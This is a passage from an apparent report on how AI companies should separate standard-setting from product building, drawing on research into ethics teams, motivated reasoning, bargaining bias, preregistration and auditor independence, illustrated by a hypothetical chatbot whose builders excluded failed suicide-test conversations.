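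A person who objects without formal authority takes a personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, without the seniority to make that decision or any protection if he did. If his company had already agreed on a written requirement, he could have pointed to it, but he would still have needed someone senior to enforce it.

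These accounts come mainly from people explaining why their work had less effect than they wanted. They may be right, but a product manager might say their advice was vague, late or mistaken. Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics field, who said his company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The director had as much reason to defend the existing arrangement as the ethics staff had to criticise it.

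The interviews also don't show whether a different structure would have changed any product. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar products, perhaps before and after a company gave a committee the power to refuse approval. They would also need records of products that never launched. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about those, so ethics staff may have had successes that outsiders can't see.

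### Passing ethics along with the code

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, most of whom had no special responsibility for ethics. They recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals. The participants lived on four continents and worked in companies, universities and open-source projects. All but one identified as men.

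They asked how modular work affects engineers' sense of responsibility. Programmers divide a large system into modules, which other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Parnas called this "information hiding" in 1972. It lets people specialise and makes large projects manageable, but an engineer can finish a module without knowing what anyone will use it for.

The engineers readily agreed that AI could cause harm, but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job. One researcher, who had developed a general way to optimise machine-learning models, saw nothing to worry about beyond the ways people could misuse any such method. Another engineer had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used, because it was open source, and he thought the client who eventually deployed the system would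 be responsible for any bias. He assumed the next engineer would know about the problem.

People who worked closer to the users could see possible harms more clearly, but they also passed responsibility to others. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

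Ethics forms often reached people who couldn't answer them. One engineer was unsure how to answer questions about the wider business, which he felt he had no authority to discuss. At another company, engineers often filled in the assessments, although a researcher who spoke to customers thought he might have been better placed. Some teams gave such work to contractors.

### Whether separate standard-setters would help

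Separate standard-setters could give engineers another group to pass ethical problems to. Some product teams in Ali and colleagues' study treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to give all the work to ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several teams or levels of management share responsibility, it can become impossible to tell who is accountable for a bad outcome. That paper and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) both cite Widder and Nafus, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that engineers still think this way.

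But the engineers in Widder and Nafus' study often passed responsibility to people who hadn't agreed to take it. The translation engineer assumed his client would deal with bias. If a company names a standard-setter, the question at least goes to someone who has agreed to answer it. Suppose the company with the customer-support chatbot had bought its language model from a supplier and planned to sell the chatbot to shops. The supplier could say its model was for general use, and the shops could say they hadn't built the chatbot. The 99% requirement would still determine what the company had to achieve before selling it.

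Clear rules seem to attract engineers' attention. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus' participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company. But people may stop looking for problems once they have dealt with whatever the rules cover. A researcher working on military AI worried about measurable bias inside weapons systems, but less about whom his customers chose to aim them at.

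Builders can also learn things that a separate group would miss. One client wanted a system for what it called "object tracking". An engineer watched the client's videos and saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the system would record their breaks as idle time. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. A standard-setter who had read only the client's description would probably not have objected.

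Widder and Nafus studied how companies divide technical work, not the effects of separating standard-setters from builders, so their findings can only suggest how to arrange that separation. The garment case is a reason to require builders to report problems the standard doesn't mention, and standard-setters to reply. Builders may also accept a decision more readily if they had a chance to contribute to it. One participant learned from an announcement that his company's leaders had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have been involved.

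### Teaching engineers instead

Steven Kelts, who teaches ethics to computer science and engineering students at Princeton, thinks companies should rely more on engineers' judgement. In the Pondering AI podcast interview *Ethics for Engineers with Steven Kelts*, he argues that engineers know which data and training goals they have chosen, so they could notice some problems before a review board does. If their boss tells them that the board will decide, they may stop looking. If their boss gives them a numerical target without explaining it, they may find the quickest way to reach it without solving the problem. He still sees a role for review boards and outside experts.

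Kelts doubts that ordinary ethics teaching is enough, partly because of a classroom study at Princeton. By his account, students who began using more ethical reasoning just gave more sophisticated arguments for what they already believed. The same effect would be worrying at the chatbot company, where the builders already had a plausible argument for removing 51 failures.

*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 volunteers from an introductory moral philosophy course and 62 students who weren't taking it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups judged controversies such as abortion, eating meat and the death penalty on a seven-point scale. They also rated their confidence in each judgement and how much they had relied on deliberation and on intuition. The researchers analysed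 the 12 controversies the course had covered.

The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' views. The philosophy students also came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition, and became more confident. Students who came to rely less on intuition tended to change their views slightly more. Increased deliberation went with greater confidence but didn't predict whether a student's views would change.

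Kelts's description goes further than the reported results. Oktar and colleagues measured how much students thought they had deliberated, not how good their arguments were. Students who reported more deliberation weren't especially likely to keep their old views. The researchers didn't assign students to the course at random, although the two groups started with similar opinions and scored similarly on measures such as open-mindedness. The students also had no product to launch. The study can't show that ethics training would make builders better at excusing a failed test, though Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that philosophical expertise can have that effect.

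In the philosophy course, half the students spent part of their weekly discussions on how intuition can bias people. This made little detectable difference, although the study may have been too small to find one. The result doesn't support the hope that builders will correct a bias once warned about it.

Kelts and some of the same researchers later studied a course on technology ethics. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 students who took the course with 315 who didn't. The researchers described products to the students without pointing out the ethical problems, then asked how they would make decisions about them. Students who had taken the course showed more awareness of possible harms and said they would give more weight to society's goals. However, they had chosen to take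 it, and the researchers don't claim that it caused the difference. Google funded the study, and the course included role-playing exercises called Agile Ethics, also the name of a course Kelts created.

Teaching can sometimes change what people do, not only what they say. UC Riverside (2020) reports a study of 1,332 students, in which some read and discussed a philosophy article about the ethics of eating factory-farmed meat and others studied charitable giving. Campus dining receipts showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* reports that the researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but few students used them and the researchers detected no effect. They couldn't tell which part of the teaching had worked.

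A student gives up very little by choosing a different lunch, but an engineer who wants to delay a launch may have to argue with a manager. Kelts gives the example of someone who says nothing because their stock options are about to vest. A course might help an engineer in that position notice a problem, but it wouldn't change what they could lose by reporting it.

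## Laboratory experiments on standards chosen before the stakes are known

Teaching does not change engineers' interest in a launch or their knowledge of the test results. Psychologists and economists have instead run experiments in which people choose criteria before they know whom the criteria will favour, or read about a dispute before they know which side they are on. None of these experiments involved AI, and researchers who repeated two of the best-known ones got weaker or different results.

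### Redefining merit to suit an applicant

Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published three hiring experiments in 2005. In the first, participants read about an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Some read that the applicant was a man, and others read the same description of a woman. Participants rated the applicant's strengths and how much each qualification mattered for the job.

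Participants rated the woman about as tough as a man with the same record, which suggests that a stereotype had not distorted what they saw in the applicant. But they tended to think a qualification mattered more when a man had it. Participants who shifted their criteria in this way considered themselves more objective, which fits Kunda's "illusion of objectivity".

The second experiment used a job that people associate with women, professor of women's studies, and participants shifted their criteria in favour of the female applicant. The third experiment used the police chief job again. Participants who chose their hiring criteria after learning the applicant's gender discriminated, while those who had to commit to criteria beforehand did not.

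Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley found a similar pattern in 2004, when they asked people to choose between a man and a woman for a job in the construction industry. One candidate had more education and the other more experience. Participants gave education more weight when the man had more of it than when the woman did. Because education and experience are both respectable reasons for a choice, researchers can detect the bias only by comparing many people's choices. Outsiders can't make that comparison when a company launches one chatbot.

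The chatbot's builders also decided what should count after seeing which answer would help them. But committing early would have a drawback for them that it doesn't have for employers in the hiring experiments. An applicant's gender has no bearing on merit, so employers lose nothing by choosing their criteria without knowing it. If the builders settled everything before reading the 60 failed transcripts, they would avoid the temptation to choose standards that help them, but they would also lose useful information.

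### Repeating the hiring experiment

In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) repeated the first of the 2005 experiments with a large sample. Uhlmann was one of the researchers, so the outcome is hard to blame on a misunderstanding of the method. The team added material from a 2007 experiment, in which Uhlmann and Cohen had found that people who felt objective relied more on their sexist beliefs.

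The original effect did not reappear. Male participants slightly preferred women for the job of police chief, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female participants showed almost no preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Among participants who thought themselves especially objective, the criteria shifted in favour of women, the reverse of the 2005 finding.

Of 194 scientists who predicted the results, 184 wrongly expected male participants to favour men. Tierney and colleagues suggest that some people now reject sexism strongly enough to favour women, and that others guess what such a study is about and try not to look sexist. Participants who had taken part in a similar study before did favour women more. The original samples were small, so the 2005 result may also have been partly due to chance.

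Tierney and colleagues didn't repeat the third experiment, in which early commitment removed the discrimination. Their results therefore don't refute that finding, but they do cast doubt on it, because commitment can only remove a bias that exists. The reversed shift among people who felt objective hints that some people still fit their criteria to a preference, but this is only a correlation, and the sample as a whole showed no shift.

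### Choosing a method before seeing its findings

Better evidence for early commitment comes from an experiment that Charles Ebersole reported in 2019 and that Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies that compared day care with care at home. The studies used different methods and reached different conclusions. One method assigned children to a kind of care at random, while the other compared statistically matched groups. Ebersole asked some participants which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found.

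Participants who hadn't committed themselves tended to reject a study's method when its findings contradicted their existing beliefs about child care, but those who had showed no such bias. The sample was large, and Ebersole preregistered this prediction, so he couldn't have chosen it to fit the data.

The experiment was also meant to separate what people believed from what they wanted to be true. Some participants thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. In an earlier and smaller experiment by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, people in this position favoured whichever method gave the answer they hoped for, but in Ebersole's experiment they favoured the method that confirmed their belief. People who already had children were about as biased as those who only planned to have them, although they had more to justify.

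These results fit Kunda's rival explanation, in which expectations rather than wishes cause the bias. Setting a standard in advance might therefore restrain builders who simply expect the chatbot to pass. A disinterested group with the same expectation would also need to commit to a standard early.

Ebersole's experiment provides little evidence about whether commitment reduces the influence of people's wishes on their judgements, because the participants' wishes had no detectable influence to begin with. The participants' salaries also did not depend on which method turned out to be valid.

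### Learning one's side after reading the case

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when people acquired a stake. They gave pairs of participants the same file about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One participant played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others afterwards, just before negotiating.

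*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a later paper on the same case by three of the same researchers, summarised the result. Participants who read the file without knowing their role showed no self-serving bias and settled more effectively. Participants in these experiments also had to predict what a judge who had read the same file had awarded the plaintiff. When they knew their roles from the start, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. Pairs whose predictions of the award differed widely were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

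Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often if they knew their roles before studying the case, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian comparison of rival models gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful and argue that the Bayesian result reflects how small the effect was.

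Both statements can be true. As an invented example, suppose an original experiment finds that early knowledge raises the rate of failed settlements by 20 percentage points, and a replication finds a rise of 4 points. If the only choice is between a 20-point effect and none, the new result is closer to none, even though a real effect of 4 points would explain it best. The replication gives some support for the direction of the effect, but a company deciding whether to reorganise its staff also needs to know how much it would gain, which may be very little.

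Hippel and Hoeppner also found that how participants weighed legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect. Those who knew their role early gave more weight to the arguments that favoured it, and this was associated with fewer settlements. Uhlmann and Cohen described a similar pattern in hiring, where people agreed about an applicant's qualifications but changed how much each one counted. The claim that the weighting caused the effect is less secure than the main result, because the researchers controlled when people learned their roles but not how they weighed the arguments.

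A company could imitate the 1995 arrangement by asking several employees to write the chatbot's requirement before deciding which of them will build it. The arrangement would work less well than in the laboratory, because everyone at the company gains something from a launch. Babcock and colleagues concede a similar problem with lawsuits, since people in an accident know immediately whether they are the victim.

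### Reducing bias in people who know their side

Real litigants can't forget which side they are on, so Babcock and colleagues looked for a remedy that would work after people knew their side. They gave the accident case to 49 pairs of business students, and each pair had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both sides made a sealed offer, and if the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Each further five minutes cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never settled, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560. The students' results counted towards their course grades.

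Before negotiating, students in 23 of the pairs read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their case and are then surprised by the judge. These students had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The other 26 pairs received no such instruction.

| | No instruction | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 of 26 (35%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
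| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These are large differences for an exercise that takes so little effort. However, a settlement shows only that two people agreed, and both may have been wrong. Early agreement saves money in a lawsuit, so Babcock and colleagues had good reason to measure how often people settled. But if the chatbot's builders and standard-setters quickly agreed to exclude 51 conversations, the public might be worse off than if the two groups had argued for a month.

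Telling people about the bias didn't correct it. In earlier experiments with the same case, participants who learned of the bias expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found something similar among students at two leading American law schools.

Spamann's students argued an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student randomly assigned to each side and one to judge. Afterwards they predicted which side would win in the Supreme Court. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The share among student judges fell in between. Both groups of advocates were predicting the outcome of the same case, so the difference shows a bias, but it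 doesn't show which side was more biased. In most classes, the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less.

In two of the six semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but the reminder made no detectable difference.

In one semester, students received their roles five days ahead, before they had read the basic law on insider trading. In the others, they had already read and discussed that law when they learned their side. The gap between the two sides was wider among the students who had learned the law first, which suggests that learning a rule before acquiring a stake isn't enough to protect people from bias. This is weak evidence, because Spamann didn't assign students to semesters at random and the reading materials also differed. But it fits the problem of vague standards. The case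 depended on what counts as a "benefit" to someone who leaks inside information, and both sides could still interpret that word as they liked after learning the general rule.

Spamann avoids the term motivated reasoning. He points to an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which people stayed biased towards a side after they had given up the role and had nothing left to gain. If that is right, a builder who moved to the standard-setting group wouldn't immediately become neutral, because they would bring a view of the evidence they had formed as a builder.

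In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report that Engel and Glöckner also offered participants €100 for an accurate prediction, but this did not reduce the bias. Stark and Milyavsky then tested the more promising exercise, listing weaknesses, on 468 students from 12 American law schools. The students acted as lawyers for one side of an imaginary injury case, predicted what a court would award and said what settlement would be fair.

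Listing the weaknesses in their own case made the students' predictions less biased. This worked even for students who strongly disliked uncertainty, who were more biased to begin with. But it did not remove the bias from their judgements of what was fair.

This is discouraging for ethical standards. People have a reason to take the weaknesses in a prediction about a court seriously because the prediction can turn out to be wrong, but no court can prove them wrong about what is fair. Deciding how reliably a chatbot must respond to suicidal users, and which conversations should count, is closer to judging a fair settlement than to predicting an award. A company that asked its builders to list the weaknesses in their argument might get a better forecast of how regulators would react and still get a biased standard.

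Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study outside the classroom, in which Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers in real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. Goodman-Delahunty's team suggested that lawyers may resist the exercise more when they are truly invested in the outcome. If so, the exercise would be least effective for people such as the chatbot's builders, who have worked on the product for months.

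Experience may not solve the problem either. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, which found that litigants often turned down settlement offers better than what they got in court. They did so about as often with experienced lawyers as with inexperienced ones. Some of these refusals were reasonable gambles that failed, and the study left out the cases that settled, where lawyers may have judged better.

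### What the experiments compared

None of the experiments had a separate group write the standard and compared the result with a standard written by the interested parties. In the table of timing and roles for the chatbot company, the experiments on hiring and child care compare the two cells in the left-hand column, because the same people choose the criteria, either earlier or later, and then apply them. The 1995 bargaining experiment is closer to a comparison across the top row, because people form their view of the same dispute either with or without a stake, and nobody knows the award. However, the people without a stake acquire one a few minutes later.

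| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Equivalent at the chatbot company | How the result has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a police chief, 2005 | Whether people chose criteria before or after learning the applicant's gender | Builders set the pass mark before or after the test | The discrimination did not reappear in 2020, and that study did not retest commitment |
| Child care, 2019 | Whether people chose a method before or after seeing its findings | Builders choose the test before or after seeing the score | A large sample and a preregistered prediction, but wishes played no detectable part |
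| Accident case, 1995 | Whether people learned their side before or after reading the file | Staff write the requirement with or without knowing that they will build the product | Same direction in 2019, but a much smaller effect |
| Accident case, 1997 | Whether people listed the weaknesses in their own case | Builders argue against their own request for a change | Worked for law students' predictions but not their views of fairness, and failed with practising lawyers |
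| Insider-trading case, 2020 | Whether people read a reminder to be neutral | A manager asks the builders to be objective | No detectable benefit, in line with earlier studies of warnings |

In the accident experiments, a neutral judge had read the file and fixed the award before the negotiations began. The parties didn't know the amount, and their guesses about it were biased even though they were rewarded for guessing well. Builders could misjudge their standard-setters in the same way, and sincerely expect a neutral person to agree that 51 conversations were ambiguous. If the 99% requirement were published, they would have less to guess. They could still be wrong about how the person who set it would rule on song lyrics, which is another reason to write down how doubtful cases will be treated before the test.

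The tasks were also much simpler than setting a standard for an AI system. Participants weighed education against experience, or one scientific method against another, and most finished within an hour. Someone who commits to "education matters more" has little room to reinterpret it when judging one applicant, but a model specification covers thousands of situations, and many of its terms need interpreting.

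Participants in these experiments also didn't have months in which to reopen the question. Once they had committed to a method, they could not call a meeting, commission a memo or wait for a more sympathetic manager. Suppose a company reviews its standard once a month during a year of development, and each review has a 95% chance of leaving it intact. The standard then has a 0.95^12, or about 54%, chance of surviving all 12 reviews. These figures are invented, but they show how a commitment that nearly always holds in a single session could still fail about half the time over a long project.

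## Research registration as a test of advance commitment

Scientists regularly make commitments lasting months or years by publishing a dated description of what they will measure before they start a study. Once they publish the results, anyone can compare the two. Outsiders can rarely do this for decisions inside a company, so science offers the largest public record of people fixing a standard before they know the results. The researchers also have more at stake than participants in the hiring and bargaining experiments, since journals favour positive results and careers depend on publication. But most researchers write their own plans, so the record mainly tests whether it matters when a standard is set, rather than who sets it.

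### Registrations, plans and Registered Reports

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Anyone who reports only the best of several measures, or of several ways of excluding data, will get such a result by chance more often than that. Preregistration is meant to prevent this practice, called p-hacking.

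The simplest form of preregistration is a short entry in a public registry, which may list only "health outcomes" as what the researchers will measure. A pre-analysis plan is much more detailed, specifying the exact outcomes, the data the researchers will exclude and the calculations they will run. With a Registered Report, a journal also sends the question and methods to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. The neuroscience journal Cortex was the first to accept Registered Reports, in 2013, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. By 2021, more than 300 journals offered them, according to The Publication Plan's *Are Registered Reports living up to expectations?* (2021).

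At the chatbot company, a bare registration would be a written promise to test how the chatbot responds to users at risk. A plan would specify the 99% requirement, the test conversations and the rule for doubtful cases. Something like a Registered Report would also require outsiders to approve the plan before the test.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

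Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on at least one measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, they could have claimed success in about half the trials, nearly the same proportion as before 2000.

But registration reached every trial at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials were no less likely to compare a drug with a placebo, which rules out tougher comparisons as the cause. They couldn't rule out better ordinary care, which leaves less for a new treatment to improve. The people designing the trials also changed, since researchers had started most of the earlier trials themselves, while the Institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones. 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding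 before 2000, so some researchers probably registered trials that were already under way.

The trials also changed in what they measured. More than half of the earlier ones measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can usually change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Only four of the later ones did. But this doesn't explain much of the gap, because on a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. Kaplan and Irvin think the association deserves more study but don't claim that registration caused the fall.

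### Positive results in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

In a Registered Report, researchers can't fit the measure to the data, and the journal can't reject the study for having a negative result. Journals' rejection of negative results could by itself account for the whole gap. Suppose 44% of all psychology studies get positive results and nobody adjusts a measure. If journals published every positive result and one in thirty of the negative ones, about 96% of published results would be positive. Both causes probably contribute, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from researchers keeping to a plan.

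Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for claims they doubt, since the journal will publish the study even if the claim fails. This selection matters less in parapsychology, where most scientists think there is no effect to find. The field had a prototype of Registered Reports long before the rest of psychology, and Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite research showing that these early reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. Even in parapsychology, sceptics may have been keener to register their studies.

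Other comparisons give smaller gaps. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, and Toth and colleagues mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, excluded Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. A 2026 review, *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, covered 515 studies linking brain measurements to psychological traits, and only 26 of them mentioned a preregistration.

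| Comparison | Kind of registration | What the researchers counted | Positive, registered | Positive, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | All formally stated hypotheses | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | Main result | 64% | 79% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | Any mention of preregistration | Studies with at least one significant result | 81% | 97% |
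| Van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration without a Registered Report | All hypotheses | 69% | 68% |

The gap is widest for Registered Reports alone and disappears in the matched comparison, which suggests that prior review and guaranteed publication matter more than registration. But the researchers counted different things, so the table is weak evidence for this. In the matched comparison, van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that corresponded to a planned hypothesis in preregistered papers, but nearly every result in the others. Minor results are less often positive, so including them may have lowered the share of positive results in the ordinary papers and hidden a real difference.

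Van den Akker and colleagues did find that the preregistered studies were better prepared. In 55% of them, researchers had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the other studies, and the median sample was 216 people instead of 116. Preregistering may have made the researchers plan more carefully, or careful researchers may be more likely to preregister. A randomised trial could separate these explanations, and Nosek (2022) proposed one for Registered Reports in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*.

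### Registration with and without a detailed plan

In economics, researchers can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) compared trials that were only registered with trials that also had a full analysis plan. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers reporting randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Of these papers, 83 described preregistered trials, and 44 of those 83 had a plan.

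If researchers adjust their analyses until a result becomes significant, too many results will fall just above the significance threshold and too few just below it. Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern. Among preregistered trials, however, the share of borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with an analysis plan than for those without one. They also estimated that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one when the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it had only a registration.

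The evidence that detailed plans work and bare registrations don't is limited. When Brodeur and colleagues added the unregistered trials to the comparison, the trials with plans did no better than the unregistered ones at the usual 5% threshold, so the 39 papers with a bare registration may simply have been unusually bad. The difference between trials with plans and those with bare registrations also vanished at the 10% threshold. Brodeur and colleagues hadn't included this comparison in their own plan. They added it after other researchers suggested it, and they describe it as exploratory.

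They also sorted the registrations into specific ones, which might name cardiac arrests, and vague ones, which might mention only health. About a third of the results in preregistered papers concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. Specific wording by itself had no clear effect on the results near the 5% threshold, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on this study. A detailed plan may also protect a researcher from a partner organisation that wants its programme to look effective, and it might protect the chatbot's builders from a sales department in the same way.

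### How often researchers depart from their plans

Clinical researchers sometimes replace the outcome they promised to measure with another, a practice called outcome switching. The COMPare project at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that 58 of the 67 trials had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. On average, researchers added more than five outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

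Many of these discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes and may not have changed anyone's conclusions. But 13 trials left out a main outcome altogether. The project didn't examine why researchers made the changes, and it accepted any change they openly declared. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which the typical study found a discrepancy in a main outcome in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies examined the effect of the switches and found that the switches favoured significant results in about half the trials.

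The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. Editors at the Annals of Internal Medicine argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that specifying them in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans can be mistaken, but the journals' reporting guidelines already allowed researchers to make changes as long as they disclosed them. The New England Journal said interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

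In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined early studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal Psychological Science. Of the 27 studies whose plans were clear enough to check, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed all its changes. The other 24 had at least one change that the researchers hadn't fully disclosed. In 12 studies, these changes affected the rules for excluding data, the same kind of rule the chatbot's builders changed when they removed 51 conversations.

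Some departures are harmless, as when one team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake and said so. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to compare with the paper. This makes sense, but it makes vague plans harder to break, so a count of broken plans will make vague plans look better than they are.

These were early attempts, but later studies don't show that the problem has gone away. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* covers 300 studies and reports that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed changes were frequent. The Transmitter reports that only 15 of 92 published studies measuring the brain's electrical activity fully followed their registered plans. Peter Clayson, who led that analysis, doesn't think the researchers were dishonest. He suspects that busy people don't bother to report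 small changes they expect to make no difference.

### What seems to make a commitment hold

Three conditions come up repeatedly in these studies, though none varied them one at a time. First, the plan has to be specific enough for a reader to tell when someone has broken it. Second, there has to be one public, dated version. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so the trial's researchers could have claimed to follow whichever suited them. Third, someone has to compare the result with the plan. Psychological Science awarded its badges without reviewing the plans, and medical journals left much of the checking to readers.

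A company could meet the first two conditions with fairly little effort, by publishing the chatbot's requirement and its rules for doubtful conversations before the test. The comparison takes more work, and whoever does it needs the authority to make the company correct its report. The COMPare team had the time and the evidence but lacked that authority, so it could only write letters.

Researchers who need to depart from a plan can also report the result under both the planned and the revised method. Van den Akker and colleagues changed one of their planned analyses because they realised it was unfair to the preregistered studies, but they also gave the result under the original method, which barely differed. The chatbot company could likewise publish both 94% and 99.05% and explain why it removed the 51 conversations, so that readers could see how much the removal changed the result.

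This may be enough for a scientific paper, because readers can draw their own conclusions and other researchers can repeat the study. But the chatbot company has to decide whether to launch, and the two scores support opposite decisions. It still needs a rule about which score counts, or a person with the authority to choose.

Registered Reports also rely on the journal's promise to publish the study whatever the result, which leaves the researchers with much less to gain from a positive one. An AI company can't copy this promise, because launching the chatbot whatever its score would defeat the purpose of the test. The company could instead promise to publish the score either way and not tie the builders' pay and promotion to a pass. Even then, the builders would want their work released and the company would want the revenue.

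A study also has a fixed question. A heart trial may test whether a drug prevents deaths among a certain group of patients over five years, and if the researchers notice something unexpected, they can label it exploratory and test it in another study. An AI standard has to cover behaviour that nobody has thought of yet. For example, users might begin asking the chatbot to help them write goodbye letters without mentioning a plan to kill themselves. If the standard didn't cover this, the company couldn't wait a year for a new version. It would need to act at once, then have the standard-setters add a dated rule for the next test.

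The AI companies revised some of their thresholds for similar reasons, since they had to build their models to learn what the models could do. Registration is therefore a better guide to running a final test, where a company can settle the questions beforehand, than to writing a model specification, which has to apply to conversations nobody has had yet.

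## Experiments on whether separated groups stay independent

Researchers who register a study usually write their own plans. Having a separate group write them adds protection only if that group stays independent of the builders. It can fail to stay independent because the builders influence it or because both groups tend to make the same mistakes.

Influence means that one group's judgments shift toward the other's. If the chatbot company pays a panel of clinicians to rule on doubtful conversations and decides each year whether to renew their contract, the panel may come to judge song lyrics the way the company does. Correlated error can occur without contact between the groups. The panel and the builders might both picture users as adults who write in full sentences, so neither group thinks of a teenager who mentions suicide in slang.

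### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audit

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factories don't set the emission limits, so the standard-setters, polluters and assessors were already separate, and the limits were in place before anyone took a reading. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, but the factory still chose and paid its auditor.

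Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial covering 473 factories. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the terms of their audits:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor instead of the factory.
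- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work properly. Factories under the old terms reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than it usually cost to take the samples and analyse them.
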